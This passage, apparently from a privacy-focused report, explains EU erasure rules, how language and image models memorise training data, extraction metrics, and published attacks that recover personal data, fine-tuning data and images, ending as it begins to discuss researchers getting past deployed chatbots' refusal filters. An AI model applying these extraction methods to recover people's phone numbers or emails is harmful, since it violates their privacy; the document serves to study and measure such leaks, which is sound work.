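If someone validly asks for their data to be erased, the provider should by default retrain the model, provided it still has the training data. It may handle several requests together and take up to three months to retrain. Removing one telephone number will rarely justify retraining a very expensive model, and the CNIL accepts filters around the system if retraining would be disproportionate. The provider must then show that the filters are effective and robust, which requires another round of attacks. It should also prefer general rules for detecting personal data to a simple blacklist of names.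 People who have already downloaded the model's parameters can run them without the filters, so the CNIL suggests contracts that require users to switch to updated versions.

If a provider trained its model unlawfully, authorities can take stronger measures. The EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on processing, and orders to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. Under the GDPR, fines for failures of security or breach notification reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For violations of the GDPR's basic principles or of people's rights, the limit is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher, compared with 3% under the AI Act.

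## Why do models memorise training data, and how is it measured?

A model can reproduce a few of its training texts almost perfectly, but most cannot be recovered word for word. Whether it can reproduce Ilse Varga's telephone number depends mainly on how often her post appeared in the training data, how large the model is and how much other text it trained on. Whether a tester finds the number also depends on how the test defines success.

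### Repetition and unpredictable strings

Training lowers the loss on each token, and learning a general pattern is often enough to do this. For example, "call" is a fair guess after "Tomato seedlings to give away," because many small advertisements continue that way. But no general pattern predicts the number that follows, "555 0142". Even a model that had learned everything about how telephone numbers are formed would give each seven-digit number a probability of about one in ten million, a loss of about 23 bits (using base-2 logarithms). Training can reduce that loss only by storing the digits in the parameters, linked to enough of Ilse's post for the model to produce them in the right place.

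One copy of the post changes the parameters slightly, and later updates from other texts may undo the change, but forty copies push the parameters in the same direction forty times. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting book passages, biographies and other texts in the training data of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose at random which texts to plant and how often, up to 256 times, so they could separate the effect of repetition from that of the text itself.

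Models memorised planted texts less when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus. The finished model had not memorised planted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

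Memorisation may also be useful. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, and that a model may have to memorise the only example of a rare type to classify the next one correctly. The theory concerns the labels in classification tasks, not next-token prediction, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether such results apply to typical datasets. The theory also fits Ilse's case poorly, because her number doesn't help predict anyone else's.

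### How much can a model hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits = log₂ max(p_model, p_ref) − log₂ p_ref

Here p_model and p_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the text. If the reference model predicts the text just as well, the result is zero. If the reference model gives Ilse's number a probability of one in ten million and the trained model gives it 84%, the trained model has memorised about 23 bits.

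To find the upper limit, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings that contain no patterns to learn. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits, from experiments with synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits with random labels. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the task and the training, but in all these experiments capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

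The hypothetical model from the threshold example has 100 billion parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it could hold 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits, or 45 gigabytes. That is 0.024 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, so the model cannot have memorised more than a small part of its training data. But it could hold about 15 billion seven-digit numbers if it stored nothing else. Although this estimate is rough, because it extrapolates from tiny models and ignores the space needed to link each number to a name, it means that limited capacity does not protect any particular number from being memorised.

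Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed training texts no more often than texts they had never seen, so the remaining successful completions came from good prediction. This result is reassuring for the average text that appears once, but less so for web data, where some duplicates usually remain after cleaning.

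### Model size, duplication and prompt length

The classic measurements come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They studied the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, whose training dataset, The Pile, is public. They gave each model the beginning of a sequence from The Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things raised the success rate:

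- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points.
- **Duplication.** Models rarely reproduced sequences with only a few copies in the data, and the rate climbed steadily as copies multiplied.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

All three relationships were roughly log-linear, meaning each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The percentages are high because the sample deliberately over-represented repeated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated, using a random sample, that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable from the largest model.

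A GPT-2 model of similar size, used as a control because it had not trained on The Pile, completed about 6% of the sequences in the main sample, compared with 40% for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Skill at predicting text therefore explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's result.

Model size predicts memorisation well within one family of models but poorly across families. T5, which learns by filling gaps in a text, memorised 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies in the training data, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size memorised 53.6%. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's training data overlapped with The Pile but were not identical to it, and its developers had removed duplicates, a defence that a later section assesses.

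Later experiments broadly confirm these findings. Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies of a text to memorise it than their 1-billion-parameter ones, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports the same effect of size for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) again found log-linear effects of model size and duplication. It also found that models memorise structurally complex text less readily when the training data contains few copies of it. A model must store an unusual string to be able to predict it, but training won't necessarily make it do so.

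Other results qualify the three regularities. Larger models reproduce more text, but *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found that a growing share of it is text the model could have predicted without memorising it. Longer prompts extract more, but *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains level off and that some passages could not be extracted even with 800 tokens. The starting point also matters, since *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* found much stronger recall near the start of a repeated passage than at random points within it.

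*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tested whether unrelated text around the prompt prevents recall in three models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The added text suppressed some borderline cases, but the models still reproduced many memorised passages, including a few that appeared only when the extra text was there.

### Discoverable extraction

The usual test for memorisation is called discoverable extraction. The tester splits a training example into a prefix of *a* tokens and a suffix of *k* tokens, often 50 each. The tester then gives the model the prefix and generates *k* tokens by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The example is discoverably extractable if the generated tokens exactly match the suffix.

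The test takes few resources and is repeatable, but the tester needs the training text. Providers have it, while outside attackers usually need the methods in the next section.

Greedy decoding can also miss text that a model reproduces often. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. The model's most probable tokens matched the first 36 tokens of a memorised suffix, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would never produce the whole suffix. With ordinary random sampling, the same model produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

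### Extraction in *n* attempts

Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. Let *q* be the probability that one random sample, given the true prefix, is exactly the true suffix. The chance that *n* independent samples all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ, so a record is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

Suppose a memorised forum post has a 50-token suffix, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the 50 probabilities gives q = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. (If the probabilities vary, the average that matters is the geometric mean, because a single token with a probability of zero makes *q* zero.)

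| Attempts (*n*) | Chance of at least one exact copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 134 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |

Strictly, 134 attempts give 49.96%, so the record is (135, 0.5)-extractable but just misses (134, 0.5).

A test that draws one sample per record would almost always pass this post as safe. With 10,000 such posts, the tester would see about 50 leaks and report a rate of 0.5%, but an attacker who tried each post 1,000 times would recover more than 99% of them. Greedy decoding would catch these posts, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable, but it would miss the Pythia example, which random sampling finds quickly. A tester who knows *q* can avoid both errors.

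A tester can calculate *q* without sampling by running the true text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. This requires access to token probabilities, and the calculation must use the same temperature and other sampling settings as the product. A tester with only a chat window has to sample, and would need about 580 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this post at least once.

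On real data, the measured extraction rate depends heavily on the test. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of The Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while the maximum rate over many attempts was 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

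Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If an attacker must be almost certain of success (p = 0.999), Pythia 2.8B reaches its greedy rate only after more than 169 attempts per email. A service that strictly limits repeated queries may therefore leak less than would be expected from the greedy rate.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no standard values for *n* and *p*, because the tolerable risk depends on the information. The values should be strict for telephone numbers, with a large *n* and a small *p*, because an attacker can check a candidate by dialling it and needs only one success. Practical tools have begun to use the measure, including the auditing framework *PrivacyGuard* (2025). *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that do not simply generate text from left to right.

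### Memorised or guessed?

A model might produce a training text by chance, especially over many attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a 50-token suffix as extracted only if its probability *q* is at least 0.1%. They checked this threshold with negative controls, which are texts the model cannot have memorised. In books published after Meta's Llama 3.1 models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations, which also appear elsewhere, came near the threshold. In the book they describe in most detail, every other passage had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

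These checks also matter in litigation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that litigants cite extraction studies without asking whether the evidence in their own case came from a valid procedure.

The 0.1% threshold does not suit short secrets. For Ilse's number, a *q* of 0.1% is only ten times the chance of a correct random guess by someone who knows the local prefix. Guessing at random 1,000 times would have a nearly 10% chance of producing her number. The problem is worse for names, because many are easy to predict. *A Prior-Aware Metric* found that, after allowing for predictability, up to 90% of the four-token named entities a model could complete did not count as memorised. A tester should therefore compare the probability of the true number with that of other plausible numbers. The section on membership tests explains how canaries, artificial records planted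 in the training data, make this comparison more reliable.

### What counts as a match?

An exact-match test is easy to score but can miss a copy that differs by only a space or a comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allow up to five single-token insertions, deletions or replacements in a 50-token suffix. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in its training data.

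| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% under random sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On the same model and text, the loosest test gives a memorisation rate four times that of the strictest. Rates stayed near zero on held-out articles, so coincidental matches alone do not explain the looser test's higher rate.

Adding up the probabilities of all near matches is hard, because replacing just two tokens gives more than a trillion variants. Estimating the total reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per sequence. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are near matches. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples and gives a lower bound, so the true rates may be higher.

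A test that counts only exact copies can miss extractable text. For Llama 2 70B, 1,289 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* had no chance of being copied exactly under the sampling settings but were extractable with small differences, often only in the spacing around a dash. The highest chance of a near copy among these sequences was above 85%.

Allowing a fixed number of edits is both too loose and too strict for personal data. Five edits could change every digit of Ilse's number and still count as a match, while "You can reach Ilse Varga at 555-0142" would fail because the wording differs from her post. A better test is to ignore the surrounding words, remove spaces and hyphens, and require the right digits beside the right name.

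Comparing texts by meaning can reveal memorisation that comparing spelling misses. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used a second model to turn texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. In one pair, a generated maths question and its training original scored 0.986 by meaning but only 0.699 by spelling, well below a common threshold of 0.9. They estimate that matching by spelling would have missed at least nine-tenths of the fine-tuning data they could extract. However, the two questions had different numbers among their answer options. This hardly matters when checking whether an exercise was copied, but a measure that overlooks different digits is unsuitable for detecting memorised telephone numbers.

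A model can also memorise a fact without its original wording. Wei and colleagues trained models on several paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and could still recover personal details by asking new questions. When the attacker knew only the person's name, the larger model trained on many paraphrases revealed more than the one trained on exact copies. Searching its outputs for training sentences would have missed much of this information.

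### Why an average hides one person's risk

A model can have a low extraction rate over a whole dataset and still be almost certain to leak particular records. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of sequences from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and measured how much of the text lay in an extractable suffix. Counting only suffixes with at least a 50% chance of extraction per attempt, this was 43% of the first *Harry Potter* novel and 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the writers suing Meta. At the same threshold, the much smaller Pythia 12B had memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim*, 0.26%, so the rule that larger models memorise more can fail for a single work.

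An average extraction rate can also be low when the risk to some people is high, so it cannot satisfy the EDPB's test for anonymity. If ten of 10,000 personal records have a *q* of 0.3 and the rest have a *q* of practically zero, the extraction rate is 0.1%, but an attacker with the right prefix has a 97% chance of recovering each of those ten records within ten attempts.

The risk to one person also depends on the type of detail and on what the attacker already knows. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised occupations, email addresses and identification numbers differently from other details in the same biographies. When the attacker already had most of a biography, their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the smaller corpus, revealed the missing detail almost every time after only 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only the name. A test that supplies only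 names will therefore understate the risk from people who know the victim, such as former colleagues. A useful report gives the highest values of *q* as well as the average, separately for each type of detail and number of copies, and states how much of the record the testers supplied.

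## How do extraction attacks recover training data?

The test for discoverable extraction starts from a known training text, which an outside attacker usually lacks. The attacker must therefore get the model to produce memorised text, then pick it out from the much larger amount of new text that the model generates. Researchers who want to prove that an attack works must also confirm that the text was in the training data.

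The attacks in this section require a model that the attacker can sample freely, usually an open-weight model or an unfiltered API. The next section covers the obstacles that commercial chatbots add.

### Generate and rank

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. OpenAI had released the model but not the dataset, so the researchers could not accidentally design their attack around the training data.

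The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, in three batches of 200,000. In one batch, the model started from an empty prompt. This gave little variety, and several hundred samples repeated the user guidelines of a single website. In another batch, the researchers set the temperature to 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The model then began its samples with unusual text but could still follow a memorised text once it had started one. In the remaining batch, they began each sample with five to ten tokens from web pages they had collected.

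They then ranked the samples. The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is about 1.1 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. Low perplexity alone is a poor sign of memorisation, because models also assign high probabilities to the numbers from 1 to 100 or to "I love you" repeated thirty times.

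The researchers therefore looked for samples whose perplexity was low compared with a second measure, such as the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2 model or the size of the text after compression with zlib. Thirty repetitions of "I love you" compress to almost nothing, so their low perplexity is unsurprising. A list of names and telephone numbers hardly compresses, so if its perplexity is just as low, the model has probably memorised it.

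Six scores and three batches gave 18 combinations. The researchers chose 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked samples from each, and confirmed that 604 of the 1,800 candidates contained memorised text. Results varied greatly by method. When the model started from an empty prompt and the researchers ranked by perplexity alone, 9 of the 100 candidates were memorised, compared with 67 when they used openings from web pages and the zlib comparison.

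Of the 604 samples, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. The model also reproduced some pages that had since disappeared from the web.

Carlini and colleagues searched the web for exact matches to the candidates, and OpenAI then searched the training data for all 1,800. OpenAI's search looked for overlapping three-word fragments close together, which allowed for small differences but could produce some false matches. The model could not have produced the most striking cases, including a random string of 87 characters, by chance.

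"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" stresses in its abstract that each extracted example appeared in just one training document, but an example could appear many times within that document. The paper lists nine random strings from single documents, and each occurred between 10 and 311 times in its document. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that GPT-2 could leak a number repeated throughout a long forum thread, but weaker evidence that it could leak a number Ilse posted once.

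However, 604 is a minimum, because the researchers inspected only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples. Their short openings also missed a lot of memorised text. None of the 273 memorised texts from the web-page batch came back reliably when the researchers reused the same opening, but nearly all did when they supplied everything before the memorised part. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that attackers also gain from varying their prompts and from querying several saved versions of the same model.

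### Steering a model towards its fine-tuning data

The right opening can also steer a model towards one part of its training data. Barbero and colleagues used the chat format, in which special markers show where the user's message and the model's reply begin. Developers usually introduce these markers only after pre-training. If a tester supplies only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes the user's message itself, and the result often resembles the fine-tuning data.

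This attack requires control over the raw input, including the markers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that control, but a chatbot's provider normally inserts the markers itself.

The researchers generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 fine-tuning examples are public, and searched those examples for the one closest in meaning to each sample. When they compared spelling instead of meaning, the model seemed to have leaked almost nothing. Using the chat marker raised the average similarity to the closest training example from 0.857 to 0.892.

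A close match in the published dataset does not fully rule out coincidence. Barbero and colleagues chose their similarity threshold of 0.95 by hand, after looking at examples. Many maths exercises follow a few standard patterns, so a model might write a near-copy of an exercise it never trained on. Comparing the same samples with a similar set of unseen exercises would show how often this happens.

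The evidence from reinforcement learning is firmer. This kind of training rewards a model for answering questions well, not for reproducing them. Even so, Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which was trained this way on maths problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ before the training to 10⁻⁵ after it. The earlier model serves as a control, since it could guess a predictable question equally well.

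The extracted data were also useful for training another model. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 of the generated samples. It scored about as well on most benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on the original data, but scored 50% on an instruction-following test, compared with 66% for the other model. This matters most to developers, whose fine-tuning data are often a trade secret. But if the garden centre fine-tuned a model on real customer chats and published the model, the same method might recover the customers' messages.

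### Names, addresses and numbers

An attacker who wants personal data often knows something about the person already. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) defines three attacks that differ in how much the attacker knows. In all three, the attacker can send the model any text and see the probability of every possible next token, but cannot see its parameters.

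Suppose the garden centre has fine-tuned a model on customer emails, one of which reads "Ilse Varga asked for a refund on 3 May".

- **Extraction:** the attacker has seen none of the emails and tries to recover as many of the names in them as possible.
- **Reconstruction:** the attacker has a redacted copy, "____ asked for a refund on 3 May", and tries to fill the gap.
- **Inference:** the attacker has the redacted copy and a list of customers that includes the right one.

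The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from Enron, and reviews of healthcare facilities. For the extraction attack, they generated 15,000 samples, about four million tokens, and used software to find the personal identifiers in them. Precision is the share of these identifiers that were in the training data, and recall is the share of all identifiers in the training data that the attack recovered. The researchers scored the other two attacks by how often the attacker's single answer was right.

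| Fine-tuning data (GPT-2 Large) | Extraction: precision | Extraction: recall | Reconstruction | Inference from 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 29.6% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 70.1% |
| Enron emails | 35.4% | 7.2% | 12.7% | 50.5% |
| Healthcare reviews | 14.3% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 28.3% |

At 30% precision, seven in ten of the identifiers were false leads, but an attacker can improve on this by stopping early. On the court cases, precision was 50% after the first 500,000 tokens and fell to 30% as the sample grew, because the identifiers that the model produced most readily were also the most likely to be real. The risk of a leak rose roughly in proportion to the number of times a name appeared in the training data, though some identifiers leaked after appearing only once.

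The reconstruction attack fills a gap in a sentence, but GPT-2 predicts each token only from the text before it. An earlier method gave the model everything before the gap and took its most probable continuation, which ignores any clues after the gap. Lukas and colleagues instead sampled 64 continuations, collected the names in them, tried each name in the gap, and chose the one that gave the complete sentence the lowest perplexity. On the court cases, this raised the success rate from 5.8% to 18.3%.

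On the emails, the ranking step chose the right name about 70% of the time when that name was among the candidates, so the main difficulty was getting the model to produce the name. An attacker with a list of customers doesn't need the model to produce it, which explains why inference succeeds much more often. Picking at random from 100 names would be right about 1% of the time.

To exclude correct guesses, the researchers did not count any identifier that the public GPT-2 model already produced or predicted correctly before fine-tuning. Such guesses are possible because the surrounding text sometimes reveals the identifier, as in "Hello ____, I like your homepage ilsevarga.example". The rule can undercount leaks, for instance when a private person shares a name with a famous actor.

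In another respect, the control is too lenient. Fine-tuning on a company's emails also teaches a model which names are common there, so it might correctly predict the manager's name in an email it was not trained on. A stricter control would be a second model fine-tuned on similar emails but not on that one.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, also applied the reconstruction method to a larger model, Llama 2 7B, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 Enron emails. Prompting with the text before an email address recovered 35.9% of the addresses. Sampling 16 candidates and ranking them using the text after the address raised this to 49.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2, which concern a different kind of identifier. Llama 2 was also trained on each email five times, which makes memorisation more likely.

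### Language models that fill gaps

GPT-2 and Llama 2 generate text from left to right, whereas a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. It learns to do this by restoring randomly hidden tokens. Such a model can directly use the text on both sides of a gap, so an attacker doesn't need the extra ranking step.

Wang and Asokan extend the definition of extraction to these models. Let x be a training text, let the mask m mark the positions to hide, and let g be the procedure by which the model fills them. The text is extracted if

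g(x ⊗ m) = x

where x ⊗ m is the text with those positions blank. If the mask hides everything after the first 50 tokens, this is the usual test for memorisation. Other masks produce tests that are impossible or awkward with a left-to-right model.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 texts and then showed them 50 tokens out of 100. LLaDA restored the other 50 exactly in 0.18% of cases when given the first half of the text, and in 0.41% when given 25 tokens from each end. When the 50 visible tokens were scattered at random, LLaDA restored 56% of the missing tokens but completed only 0.37% of the texts exactly. The 56% figure alone would greatly exaggerate the leak, because many of the missing tokens are easy to guess from their neighbours.

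The more serious threat is an attacker with a redacted copy of the training data. For example, a court might order a company to release its emails with the personal details blacked out. The attacker can put the blanks exactly where the redactions are and ask the model to fill them. In the Enron emails, this recovered the following shares of details exactly:

| Model | Email addresses, before fine-tuning | Email addresses, after | Telephone numbers, before fine-tuning | Telephone numbers, after |
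|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 1.4% | 40.5% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| Dream-7B | 2.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 35.8% |

If the test allows up to two wrong tokens, LLaDA's result for telephone numbers rises to 41.3%. An attacker could try the remaining possibilities one by one.

Wang and Asokan take the rise after fine-tuning as confirmation that the models recalled real training data rather than guessing. This is convincing for telephone numbers but less so for email addresses, because many companies build them from the employee's name. A model that has learned a company's pattern could work out a new employee's address from the name in the message, even if that address was never in the training data. The unmodified model would not have learned the pattern, so comparing it with the fine-tuned model does not show whether the fine-tuned model recalled an address or worked it out.

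The results show that a test designed for left-to-right models can understate how much training data a diffusion model leaks. Given only the text before each email address, LLaDA recovered 16.3% of the addresses and Dream 2.9%, well below the figures in the table. The results do not show that diffusion models leak more than other language models, since Llama 2 leaked more email addresses under the ranking attack than LLaDA did here.

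Models that fill gaps in text can also recover a user's message from the reply. After fine-tuning on example conversations, LLaDA reconstructed 3.4% of the users' messages exactly from the replies, and Dream reconstructed 1.8%. Wang and Asokan warn that someone who has a deployed model's output could recover the question behind it. This warning goes further than the experiment, which used conversations from the training data. If a user's conversation was never in the training data, the model has no memorized copy of the question to reproduce.

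### Image generators

Many image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a text description. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) adapted the generate-and-rank method to Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on 160 million captioned images. Their attack used captions from the public training data but not the model's parameters.

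The researchers first searched the training data for near-duplicates and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images. They generated 500 images for each caption, or 175 million in total, with different random noise each time. Different noise normally produces different images, but a memorised image tends to reappear. The researchers therefore flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were almost identical to each other, and then compared those images with the training data.

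A strict measure of pixel distance confirmed 94 extracted images. A check by eye raised the total to 109, about one for every 3,200 captions. In 58% of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the researchers chose to search for duplicated images.

Imagen, a larger model from Google, was more vulnerable. The same method extracted 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. The researchers also tried the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training data and extracted three, each of which appeared only once in the data. A similar attempt on 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion's training data extracted none. The three Imagen cases matter most for someone like Ilse, whose photograph may appear on only one web page. But Imagen's training data are not public,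 so outsiders cannot check these cases.

Confirming a match is harder for images than for text, because two different pictures of a clear blue sky have almost the same pixels. This became a problem when Nasr and colleagues generated a million images from 16 small models trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures. With a fixed distance threshold, nearly all the apparent matches were skies and green landscapes. The researchers therefore measured whether the closest training image was unusually close:

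relative distance = d(x̂, x) / (0.5 × average distance from x̂ to its 50 nearest training images)

Here x̂ is the generated image, x is the closest training image, and d is the pixel distance. Suppose a generated sky is 0.06 from its closest match and, on average, 0.06 from the 50 nearest images. Its relative distance is 2, so the match is not evidence of copying. A generated car might be 0.07 from its closest match but, on average, 0.2 from the 50 nearest images. Its relative distance of 0.7 suggests a copy, even though its pixel distance is greater than the sky's. The researchers identified 1,280 extracted images this way, or 2.5% of the collection.

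Later attacks need less computation or less prior knowledge. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that some memorised images appear after a single denoising step, so an attacker can test a caption with far less computation. It also extracted images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose parameters are secret.

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, search for memorized images without using captions. They take any image, add some noise, have the model remove the noise, and repeat this up to 10,000 times. Most images keep changing, but occasionally the process settles on one image for hundreds or thousands of rounds, which suggests the model may have memorized it. From Stable Diffusion they recovered logos, product photographs, and furnished rooms that online shops use as templates.

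The attacker must be able to add a chosen amount of noise partway through the process, which a public website would not normally allow. The researchers confirmed their finds by reverse image search, which shows that a picture is on the web but not that it was in the training data. Earlier work, however, had traced two of the rooms to duplicated training images. The researchers present a selection of finds instead of a total, so nobody can yet say whether the method recovers more than earlier methods.

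*MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steers the generator with a membership test, which estimates how likely it is that an image was in the training data. At some of the generation steps, the method applies the test to the partly formed image and adjusts the image to raise the estimate. This requires access to the model's parameters. In 250,000 attempts on Stable Diffusion v1.5, the method recovered 27 different training images, compared with 7 for the best version of the older approach.

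A generator steered by a score may learn to satisfy the score without reproducing training images. Early versions of the attack by Mei and colleagues produced blurred images that scored well but were not in the training data. The researchers reduced this problem by requiring each image to score well after random changes to its colour, size and position, and by hiding part of the image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the number of confirmed images from 18 to 141. They counted an image only after a separate distance check and an inspection by eye, because a high score could not prove that the attack had worked.

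Some newer image generators build a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as GPT-2 builds a text. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) found that these generators leak more about their training data than diffusion models do. It checked for false positives using similar images from outside the training data. The same control would have strengthened several of the text experiments.

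### Facts that were never in the training data

A model can also infer private facts that were never in its training data, as in the earlier example of Ilse's photographs and anonymous posts, but this is not extraction. The "inference" attack of Lukas and colleagues counts as extraction despite its name, because the missing detail was in the training data.

The boundary is less clear when a model has learned a great deal about a subject. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-2 could complete a San Francisco address with a correct postcode, which they treat as general knowledge. Stable Diffusion can produce a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama that does not closely match any one training image. Nasr and colleagues do not count this as extraction, but they accept that new pictures of recognisable people can also harm privacy.

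Sharma and Martiniani suggest a way to tell a memorised image from a learned idea. They prompted Stable Diffusion with a caption until the image settled, then removed the caption and continued adding and removing noise. A portrait that the model was known to have memorised remained for another 1,000 rounds in four of five runs. A famous album cover, which the model could only approximate, disappeared within a few rounds. The test can miss some memorised images because they are much less stable than others.

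For text, a tester can use the controls described above, either a model that never trained on the record (such as the version from before fine-tuning) or similar records from outside the training data. If a model does equally well without having seen the record, the answer came from general knowledge or the prompt.

A tester should report the two kinds of disclosure separately because they need different remedies. Removing Ilse's forum post before training would stop the model from memorising her number from it, but the model could still use her photographs to work out where she lives.

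## Do the safeguards of deployed chatbots prevent extraction?

Safeguards make extraction from a commercial chatbot harder, but researchers have got past them on products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Most of the recent evidence concerns famous books, so it is a weaker guide to whether someone could extract a detail like Ilse Varga's telephone number, which may appear on only one or two web pages.

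### Between the user and the parameters

Suppose a chatbot's model has memorised Ilse's post, and a stranger types in the opening words. The provider's software wraps them in the chat format, so the model treats them as a message to answer rather than a text to continue. Chat training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, also teaches the model to refuse some requests for private details or copyrighted text. If the model starts to print the number anyway, a separate filter may block the output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response instead of a book passage, along with a code for "recitation" and the book's title.

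The provider can also limit how many requests an account sends, and close accounts that break its terms. These measures matter because most attacks need many attempts. But a limit strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop business customers who send thousands of requests. In the book experiments described below, the researchers often sent hundreds of requests in a row without interruption.

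Chat training is the only one of these obstacles that changes the model's parameters.

### What chat training leaves in place

Chat training makes a helpful reply or a refusal more likely than a memorised continuation, but no step in it erases Ilse's digits. It is also far shorter than pre-training, so it probably overwrites little of what the model memorised earlier.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues ran the usual test for discoverable extraction on two OpenAI models, using the 1,000 longest training texts they had already extracted from ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chat model, completed 3.5% of them exactly and another 4% almost exactly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation, completed 75% exactly.

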